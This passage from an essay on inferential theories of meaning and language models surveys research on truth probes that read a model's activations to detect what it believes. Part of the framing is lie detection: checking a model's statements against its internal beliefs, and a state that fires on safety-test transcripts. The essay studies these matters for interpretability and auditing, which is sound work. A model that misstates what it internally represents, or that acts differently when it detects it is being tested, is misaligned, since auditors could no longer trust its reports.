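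Defenders of the descriptive approach can reply that people tend to correct their own errors, or they can idealise, as physicists do when they ignore friction. But people may correct an answer wrongly, and Block admits he is unsure how far to idealise. For example, gamblers commonly infer that a run of red makes black more likely, and he leaves open whether that inference is part of the role of their words. The descriptive approach is still easier to apply to a model, because a researcher can record the model's pattern of inferences without first deciding whether a model can be answerable for anything.

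### A vocabulary of two sentences

In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom provide a way to calculate inferential roles. According to *Lecture 3*, Daniel Scott Kaplan adapted the underlying method from Jean-Yves Girard's work on linear logic. A small example shows how it works. Take it as given that Tibbles is a cat, and consider only two sentences:

- *q*: "It has four legs."
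- *r*: "It lost a leg."

An implication has a set of premises on the left of an arrow and a set of conclusions on the right. It is good if nobody could coherently accept all the premises while rejecting all the conclusions. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set. Three implications are good because of what the sentences mean:

- ∅ ⇒ *q*: Given only that Tibbles is a cat, it would be out of order to deny that it has four legs.
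- ∅ ⇒ *q*, *r*: It would be incoherent to deny both that Tibbles has four legs and that it lost one. (This ignores cats born with three.)
- *q*, *r* ⇒ ∅: It would be incoherent to accept both sentences, so they are incompatible.

An implication is also good if the same sentence is on both sides, because nobody can coherently accept and reject one sentence at once. With two sentences there are four possible sets of premises and four possible sets of conclusions, which makes 16 implications:

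| Premises | Conclusions: ∅ | *q* | *r* | *q*, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | convention | good | not good | good |
| *q* | not good | good (overlap) | not good | good (overlap) |
| *r* | not good | not good | good (overlap) | good (overlap) |
| *q*, *r* | good | good (overlap) | good (overlap) | good (overlap) |

The cell with nothing on either side is a matter of convention and does not affect what follows.

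The implication ∅ ⇒ *q*, which concludes from no premises that Tibbles has four legs, is good. Adding the premise *r*, that Tibbles lost a leg, defeats it, so *r* ⇒ *q* is not good. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding a premise never invalidates a valid argument.

The role of an implication is the set of additions under which it stays good. An addition can put sentences on the left, on the right or on both sides, so there are again 16 possibilities. For ∅ ⇒ *q*, they work out as follows:

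- If the addition puts nothing on the left, the result is ∅ ⇒ *q* or ∅ ⇒ *q*, *r*, and both are good. This covers four additions.
- If it puts *q* on the left, alone or with *r*, then *q* is on both sides and the result is good. This covers eight.
- If it puts only *r* on the left and includes *r* on the right, then *r* is on both sides and the result is good. This covers two.
- If it puts only *r* on the left and does not include *r* on the right, the result is *r* ⇒ *q*, which is not good. This covers the remaining two.

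The role of ∅ ⇒ *q* therefore contains 14 of the 16 additions. This role describes *q* as a conclusion. The role of *q* ⇒ ∅ describes it as a premise and contains 12 additions. Together, the two roles make up the content of *q*. The corresponding roles for *r* each contain 12. The difference comes from the presumption that cats have four legs. Without ∅ ⇒ *q*, swapping *q* and *r* would leave the table unchanged.

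A researcher could fill in the same table with a model's answers. The seven overlapping cells and the empty one need no questions, which leaves eight to test. For *r* ⇒ *q*, the researcher would tell the model that Tibbles is a cat that lost a leg, and ask whether someone who accepted this could coherently deny that Tibbles has four legs. Asking each question many times in different words would give a rate of agreement for each cell. If a model had learned "cats have four legs" so rigidly that it treated *r* ⇒ *q* as good, the role of ∅ ⇒ *q* would contain all 16 additions, so nothing would defeat the inference. If the model also treated *q* and *r* as incompatible, its answers would rule out both accepting and denying that the injured Tibbles has four legs.

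Hlobil and Brandom's table records which positions are coherent. A table of a model's answers records only which positions the model treats as coherent. A model may also classify an inference correctly when asked about it but fail to make it when writing about something else.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a graded alternative, which Block discusses. Two sentences A and B have the same role if, for every other sentence C,

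P(A | C) = P(B | C)

Here P(A | C) is the degree of belief in A given C. This captures the case of Tibbles, since the probability of four legs is high for a cat and very low for a cat that has lost a leg. Harman objected that nobody could reason this way, since even thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion conditional probabilities. Block adds that Field's account leaves out how people think of new hypotheses. The probability that a language model assigns to the words "Tibbles has four legs" depends on how people write as well as on how likely the claim is, so a researcher cannot take P(A | C) directly from the model's output.

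### Inference and association

A symbol's inferential role includes only those of its effects that bear on inference or decision. If it included every effect, the theory would have little to do with reasoning. Happy thoughts may improve a person's health, for example, but better health is not part of what they mean. Block compares picking out the right effects to describing the role of herring in human meals. Such a description leaves out any effects of herring that have no bearing on human dining.

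An account of meaning based on inference must also distinguish inferences from associations. Hearing "salt" makes people think of pepper, but they don't treat the presence of salt as proof of pepper. In a language model, the word "cat" probably makes "dog" more likely to appear soon afterwards, although "Tibbles is a cat" rules out "Tibbles is a dog". The distinction matters especially for language models because they learn by predicting which words go together.

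Negation is one useful test of whether a system is making an inference or only associating words. "Tibbles is not a cat" has much the same associations with purring as "Tibbles is a cat", but gives no reason to expect purring, so a system that makes inferences should respond to the whole claim and not just to the words in it. It should also reason backwards, from "Felix is not an animal" to "Felix is not a cat", as in Block's example. Finally, it should withdraw a conclusion for the right reasons. If it has inferred that Tibbles has four legs, it should give that up on learning that Tibbles lost a leg, but not on learning that Tibbles lost a collar, even though the two sentences look alike.

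A model might pass all these tests because it had learned a huge number of statistical patterns. Under the descriptive approach, the model is making inferences regardless of where the patterns came from, as long as its transitions have the structure of inference, including in cases unlike anything in its training text. Brandom would also require the model to treat one claim as a reason for another, which raises the question of answerability.

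The tests also show why the usual experiments with features are not enough to establish inference. If amplifying a cat feature makes a model mention cats, the effect could be an association. It would be better evidence of inference if the amplification led the model to conclude that the animal in a story was not a reptile and could not be someone's dog.

### What a model can learn from text

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words but could not pick out a coconut. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" without being able to point to it, and can reason about a king of San Francisco although there isn't one.

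Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not seem to depend on what actual stamps are like. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Roughly, they are all things that people pay for and attach to letters to have the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning lies mainly in these connections to payment, letters and delivery. A model that assigns high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered has therefore acquired part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

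They also explain how a model could learn such roles from text. People's concepts influence what they write, so text carries traces of the connections between those concepts. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produces them. Whether a particular model has learned these roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which cannot be determined from its architecture or training data.

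This is a good reply to the claim that text-only models cannot have any meanings. But much of the evidence concerns similarity rather than inference. Piantadosi and Hill cite findings that the arrangement of words in a model's vector space matches human judgements of similarity, size and danger. "Cat" and "dog" are close together in this space, although nothing can be both. Such relations support the structural theories of the previous section at least as well as they support a theory based on inference. Piantadosi and Hill also mention tasks in which models answer questions or solve unfamiliar logic problems. These are more relevant because they require the models to draw conclusions.

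Researchers disagreed about the octopus thought experiment well before the latest models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Arai and Tsugawa go further than Piantadosi and Hill and argue that Brandom's theory is a better general account of language models than theories based on truth or on the distribution of words. They point out that nobody programs rules of logic into these models. A model learns to go from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" directly from examples of use, without first learning a general premise that logically justifies the step. They compare human ratings of a model's answers to the way people correct one another, and conclude that what counts as true for a model depends on agreement between the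 model and the people it talks to.

In one argument that models do not represent the world, a developer replaces every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably come to believe it. But a child whose teachers all lied about apples would believe it too, and nobody would conclude that the child's thoughts did not represent apples. The example shows that models depend on testimony and so can be systematically wrong. On most theories, a model must represent something to be wrong in this way.

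Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge several limits to their case. Brandom's theory applies to rational beings that use concepts in reasoning, and they leave open whether models qualify. The theory treats whole propositions as the basic units of meaning, while models compute with continuous lists of numbers. It also gives assertion a special place, and models may not distinguish assertions from other uses of language as it requires. Finally, Brandom identifies names by substitution, and models do not find them that way. The first two limits matter most for attributing beliefs, because a belief is an attitude to a proposition and must be available as a reason.

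### Whether two systems can share a concept

The best-known objection to inferential theories is that they make meaning holistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* explains that the inferences people accept with one word depend on what they mean by other words, so the role of each word depends on the whole language. No two people accept all the same inferences. If every inference contributes to meaning, then no two people mean the same thing by "cat", and nobody can learn a new fact about cats without changing their concept of a cat. Similarly, a language model trained further on veterinary textbooks would end up with a different concept, so its developer could not say that it had learned more about cats.

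One reply is that only some inferences determine meaning. Someone who doubts that tigers are dangerous may still have the concept of a tiger, while someone who doubts that they are animals perhaps does not. This reply seems to require a distinction between claims that are true by meaning alone and claims that depend on facts. W. V. Quine attacked that distinction, arguing that people could revise any claim in response to experience. Block raises the separate problem that if only inferences that hold by definition count, "cat" and "dog" may have the same role, since most of what distinguishes cats from dogs is not a matter of definition.

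Arai and Tsugawa argue that the distinction does not exist for language models, because a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way. A model may learn both claims the same way but could still treat them differently afterwards. After reading about a herd of gentle brown cows, it might give up the claim about cows. After reading about a married man who called himself a bachelor, it might instead conclude that he was misusing the word. A researcher could therefore find out which inferences a model keeps despite apparent counterexamples, even though nothing in the training text marked those inferences as special.

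Block favours another reply, which is to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. On this view, two people, or a person and a model, share a concept to the extent that their inferences agree. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this assumes what it should explain. To count how many inferences two people have in common, we have to know when they are making the same inference, and that seems to require that they already share the concepts in it.

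The objection is serious for a general theory of meaning but less damaging to a comparison of two systems that use English. A researcher can give both systems the same sentences and compare their answers without assuming that each sentence means exactly the same to both. If the answers agree across hundreds of sentences about cats, animals, legs and pets, the hypothesis that the two systems share the meanings of these words explains the agreement well. On this approach, however, having a concept is a matter of degree, and the result depends on which inferences the researcher tests.

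Fodor and Lepore also objected that inferential roles do not combine as meanings should. The meaning of "rattling snake" depends on the meanings of "rattling" and "snake", but someone may infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake" without inferring it from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake" alone. Block replies that this inference may not help determine meaning or, if it does, that the role of "snake" can include how the word behaves in combination with "rattling".

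### Links to perception, action and things

Inferences connect claims to other claims, and people also see cats, pick them up and feed them. Brandom distinguishes three positions on whether inference is enough:

- Weak inferentialism holds that a concept must have an inferential role, but that other things may also be necessary.
- Strong inferentialism, which Brandom accepts, holds that inferential role is enough if it includes the perceptions that lead to a claim and the actions that result from it.
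- Hyper-inferentialism holds that the inferences between claims are enough without any such links.

Arai and Tsugawa say that a text-only model fits hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, while a model that also processes images could fit the strong version. They don't think the difference matters to their argument. It matters if Brandom's theory is the standard, since a text-only model might reason perfectly about red things and still not meet his requirement for the concept of red. It would come closer with "prime number", since nobody sees or touches prime numbers. Models that process images or use tools have at least some of the missing links to perception and action. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* also concludes that inferentialism needs to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

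Inferences between claims also don't settle what the claims are about. The table for Tibbles fits many other pairs of sentences. For example, the same implications are good and the roles are identical when the subject is a kettle, *q* is "It is in one piece" and *r* is "It broke". Adding sentences about fur, milk and electricity would soon distinguish cats from kettles, but it is not obvious that adding more would ever leave only one interpretation.

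Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows that two people can make all the same inferences with a word and still refer to different things. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. When someone on Earth says "water", they are talking about H2O, while their double on Twin Earth, who makes the same inferences with the word, is talking about XYZ.

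Harman answers by letting roles extend into the world. The Earth speaker's use of "water" begins with encounters with H2O and leads to drinking it, so the two speakers' roles differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this makes people partly ignorant of what they mean, since someone may know nothing about the chemistry that helps determine it. Other philosophers reply that truth needs no deep connection between words and things, and that there is little more to the idea of truth than that "Water is wet" is true if and only if water is wet. This view suits inferential theories but is of limited use to an auditor who needs to know whether a model's states are about tests or about the wording typical of tests.

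### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that inferential roles cannot make what language models write meaningful. Their premises are that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

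The example for the first premise is someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment seems to depend on what the speaker intended. If the speaker meant the animal and the object turns out to be a cricket bat, most people would say the speaker had said something false. Conventions do not remove the need for intentions, because a speaker still has to use a word according to one convention rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" may concern a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

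These intentions need not be conscious or complicated. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, a speaker intends "bat" to mean the animal if the thought that leads to the sentence contains the concept of that animal. They deny that models have even these simple intentions. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that models learn only correlations between tokens in training, and that the same architecture could process proteins or brain scans without any way to distinguish them from text.

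The claim about encoding is true only of the model's input. After the model applies attention, its activations for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Arai and Tsugawa make the same point about river banks and financial banks. If an internal state specific to the animal led a model to write "bat", and changing that state led it to write about cricket, the model would have something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of a speaker. They would still deny that the state was a concept of bats, but they would need a theory of content to support this, and the fact that models learn from tokens does not provide one. Their argument is more persuasive when a model writes the sentence about the window with no context, because there may then be no fact about which kind of bat it meant.

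Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply directly to inferential theories using the word "and". Suppose a model always follows the standard rules, going from A and B separately to "A and B", and from "A and B" to each part. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, but no one would say that the gate means "and". The rules define the concept only if A and B are claims that can be true or false, and they hold that a model's outputs are not claims.

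The logic gate example shows that conforming to the rules for one word is not enough, but inferential theories do not usually consider one word alone. Nothing in a single gate supports its inputs, follows from them or rules them out, while a model that writes "Tibbles is a cat and Tibbles is asleep" may go on to infer that an animal is asleep. A computer running a language model also contains many logic gates, so even if one gate means nothing, it does not follow that a system made of them means nothing. Indeterminacy remains a difficulty, since another large system might have the same structure but a different subject.

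Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate that difficulty with an imagined community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something different by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights as one trained on English speakers' text. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistics, not to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the model's output. But the case resembles Twin Earth, where two people reason in the same way about different things. Many philosophers respond to Twin Earth by saying that inferential role is only part of meaning. Philosophers have not generally concluded that the two people's words are meaningless.

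### Mixed theories

Block's own theory divides meaning into two parts. The internal part is the role of a state in the system's reasoning, and the external part is its relation to things in the world, which a causal theory might explain. The word "water" differs between Earth and Twin Earth only in the external part. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share the external part, because they are about the same person, but differ in the internal part, which is why someone can believe one and not the other. The two models in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example would share the internal part and, if text gives them an external part, differ in that.

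Another way to combine the theories is to apply each to different types of mental state. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers finds information more useful for explaining perception and use more helpful for explaining abstract thought. J. R. G. Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), explains the content of perception by its function, and the content of beliefs and desires by the interpretation that makes the subject most rational. For a model that processes images, such a theory might use information to explain why a state produced by a photograph represents a cat, and inference to explain the model's concepts of ownership or evidence.

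Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two parts of meaning, inferential role and truth conditions. If they are independent, a sentence could have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who accepts that sentences have both faces this question, whether or not they count both as parts of meaning. His reply is fair but leaves the question unanswered, and researchers who study models may need an answer. Suppose that a state is active on exactly the transcripts that come from safety tests, but the model uses it only to draw conclusions about how formal its answer should be. The state represents a test if judged by the information it carries, and a formal occasion if judged by the inferences the model draws from it. Researchers could apply a theory that uses information for perception and inference for thought only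 after deciding whether a language model that reads a transcript is perceiving or thinking.

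## Evidence from reading activations: the search for a representation of truth

A cat feature would fire on both "Tibbles is a cat" and "Tibbles is not a cat", so it can't show which one a model believes. Researchers looking for beliefs have therefore searched inside models for something that separates statements the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false, whatever their subject. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe it as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A researcher who could read this tag could check a model's statements against its beliefs.

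### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers write a set of statements, label each one true or false, and run them through the model. For each statement they record a single activation, usually from the last token, because attention in these models only passes information forwards and no earlier token can reflect the whole statement. The probe receives only this activation, not the statement itself, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe until this number is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

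Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained some of the first probes of this kind. They expected models to represent truth because it affects what comes next in a text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that people used to believe this, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", a writer is more likely to move on to other planets. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. On average, the probes classified 71% of statements correctly for one model and 83% for another. Asking the first model directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, worked only slightly better than guessing.

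Azaria and Mitchell took this as evidence of what the model "believes", mainly because the probes worked on new subjects. A probe that had only memorised facts about animals would not help with cities. The probes are also unlikely to be computing the truth themselves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by giving a model random weights. On statements about animals, probes trained on the randomised model's activations did little or no better than chance, while probes trained on the original model's activations separated true from false perfectly.

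So the activations carry information about truth, which satisfies the information condition. But they might do so only because they track something that usually correlates with truth. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), researchers can train a probe only on statements they are sure how to label. That excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about economics. Nearly all the remaining true statements are also easy to verify online, widely believed and acceptable to say. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement would therefore do about as well on the remaining statements as one that detected truth. The two probes would differ only on contested questions, where an auditor would most like to know what the model believes.

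### Finding truth without labels

Labels also limit researchers to what people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a pattern they thought few other features of a model would share.

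The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and turns each into a pair of texts. One text, x⁺, answers "Yes" and the other, x⁻, answers "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. Finally, they train a probe *p* to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

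(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The part before the plus sign is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything. The confidence term, after the plus sign, prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Here is how the loss works out for some possible answers about cats:

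| p(x⁺): "Yes" is true | p(x⁻): "No" is true | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe's outputs cannot be the model's credences and at best indicate which statements the model believes outright. The last two rows have the same loss, although one of them classifies "cats are mammals" as false. The method can sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true.

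The early results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This did not affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model did not fall, which suggested that the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

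However, many properties besides truth reverse when "Yes" changes to "No", such as whether the answer agrees with the opinion of someone called Alice. Suppose such a property has the value *s* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *s* for the "No" text, where *s* is either 0 or 1. A probe that detects this property has a consistency term of (s − (1 − (1 − s)))² = (s − s)² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, since either *s* or 1 − *s* is zero. Any such property therefore gives the lowest possible loss.

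In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result. The proof does not show which of the many perfect probes training would find, so they also tested whether the result mattered in practice. In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts at random and "Shed" to the other half. Many of the probes achieved a low loss by favouring "positive" after "Banana" and "negative" after "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In another experiment, the prompts said what Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of classifying the review. The method seems to find whichever suitable property is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to have similar trouble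 distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text knows.

### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on simple negations. They trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%. Probes trained with the consistency method reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and most of them had learned only to detect which sentences contained a negation.

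An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50% would be, because it means the probes got negations systematically wrong. They may have been detecting whether the things mentioned in a sentence are associated with each other. The Earth is associated with orbiting the Sun whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". If so, the probes had found the kind of association that negation is supposed to distinguish from inference.

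In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to distinguish truth from how probable a text is. For example, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. In one model, the truth of statements about cities correlated at 0.85 with the probability of the text, but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. They therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that a probe that relied on probability would get half of them wrong. Training on both improved the probes' performance on other subjects. For the two larger models they tested, probes trained only on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. This is hard to explain unless the models represent something quite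 general. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this could be whether people commonly believe a statement rather than whether it is true, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of why negation causes so much trouble. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions. True statements score higher than false ones along the first, a general truth direction, whether or not they are negated. They score higher along the second, a polarity direction, only if they are affirmative, and lower if they are negated. Two directions were still enough for statements containing "and" or "or" and for statements in German, and the same pattern appeared in several model families.

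A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the failures. Suppose that a true statement scores *g* on the general direction and a false one −*g*. On the polarity direction, true affirmatives and false negations score *k*, while false affirmatives and true negations score −*k*. If a researcher trains a probe on affirmatives alone, by taking the difference between the average true activation and the average false one, the probe will weight the two directions in proportion to *g* and *k*. Up to a constant, its scores for true statements are then:

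- g² + k² for a true affirmative
- g² − k² for a true negation

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. The probe always classifies affirmatives correctly, but it gets every negation wrong if *k* is larger than *g*, and it cannot distinguish true negations from false ones if the two are equal.

Which direction is stronger seems to depend partly on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that inconsistency in the models, not the probes, caused the earlier failures. But they counted anything better than chance as a success, which is a low standard for a representation of truth.

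How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using six kinds of statement about cities and three kinds of arithmetic. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe always ranked the false statement higher. In a model with 32 layers, probes trained on simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of these facts, their accuracy by this measure was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

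The strength of the two directions changed to match. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. If we use these percentages for k² and g² in the calculation above, a true negation scores −0.28 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, so we should expect the reversal and the later recovery. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, in which it has identified what goes together but has not finished processing "not".

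Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even in the last layers of a 60-layer model, where the processing of a short sentence should have been complete, so differences between models or training sets must matter too. Poulis and colleagues also found limits in later layers. A probe trained on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was present but lay along a different direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple facts also changed the direction, making it almost perpendicular to the original. The models were small, and larger ones may have a more unified representation. For these models, though, the term "the truth direction" is misleading without a specified layer, type of statement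 and prompt.

### Truth over the course of a conversation

A probe that passes every test on single sentences may still fail in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They found a direction in its activations that separated factual from non-factual answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The scores along this direction reversed, so that wrong answers now scored as factual. Perhaps the direction had only represented which answer the model was supposed to give.

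To rule this out, they trained new probes on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that only a direction that stayed the same in both could succeed. They then replayed written conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. But on questions about the conversation's topic, answers that had scored as factual at the start scored as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, but on general questions only from 99% to 95%.

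Lampinen and colleagues do not think that the model's beliefs had changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect, and the readings changed very little after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to whatever role the model is playing. This closely resembles the problem with Alice, except that the probe now detects the opinions of the character the model is speaking for.

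People also change their minds during conversations, so a change in the readings is compatible with belief. The case for a real change of belief would be stronger if the model had been given a reason and had revised related claims to match. The readings for general science questions stayed stable, which suggests that the effect did not spread far. That fits playing a role better than holding a belief. But a person can also hold odd beliefs about chakras alongside ordinary ones about sound, and the experiments did not test closely related claims outside the conversation.

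Size seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. In Bao and colleagues' results, the most capable model was the most consistent across negation. In Lampinen and colleagues' results, the readings changed little over a conversation for a model with 4 billion parameters, but much more for models with 12 and 27 billion. One possible explanation is that more capable models are better at working out what is true according to a text or a speaker, and that the probes detect this in addition to what the model itself takes to be true.

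### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal is the most developed standard for deciding whether a probe has found beliefs. It requires an internal representation to have accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more a representation has of each, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer. It matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can look for mistaken beliefs later. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on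 the statements that researchers can label. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate at first but stopped being accurate when the word "not" was added to the statements.

A representation is coherent if the readings for related sentences fit together. A sentence and its negation should get opposite readings, "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading as the same two claims in the other order, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. One reason to require coherence is that theories of rational belief generally hold that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Another is that a measurement that changes with the wording is unreliable. If a model gave one reading to "Seven is larger than two" and a very different one to the claim that two is no larger than seven, it would also be unclear what the model believed. Researchers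 can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two claims should get opposite readings. The experiments with Alice show that coherence alone is too weak a requirement, because Alice's opinions can be coherent too.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading activations to work across subjects. If it does, researchers can train a probe on cities and arithmetic and use it to find out what a model thinks of a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they require this partly for convenience. A model could track truth differently for every subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no general way to find them. They also allow for a more complicated method, such as one that reads later layers when a sentence is more complicated,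 provided that it works widely. The results on counting and prompts suggest a single direction will not be enough, at least for small models.

The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone could forecast well by reversing the tips, but the forecasts wouldn't be the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to the original tips. A probe might similarly extract accurate answers that play no part in what the model does. To test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false, and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on the representation.

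Marks and Tegmark had already run a simpler test, in which a model labelled statements about Spanish words as true or false. Adding their truth direction to the activations for false statements moved one model 85% of the way towards treating them as true. But a direction based only on the difference between likely and unlikely text moved it 70% of the way, even though that direction was poor at classifying true and false statements in general. So the model's use of a direction is also not enough by itself to show that the direction represents truth.

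### Coherence as a test of inference

The coherence requirement is very close to the inferential criterion. If a sentence and its negation must get opposite readings, the model has to treat them as incompatible. Similarly, suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a reading of 0.6 and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" a reading of 0.9. These readings break the laws of probability, because the longer claim implies the shorter one and so cannot be more likely. To avoid this mistake, the readings must respect the inference from "A and B" to "A".

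The requirement even covers material inferences. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model's readings should be the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and they note that logical rules for words such as "and" and "not" do not connect these sentences. The connection comes from the meanings of "left" and "right", as in Brandom's example about California and New York. Herrmann and Levinstein test activations for the same inference that a philosopher would use to check whether a speaker understood "left".

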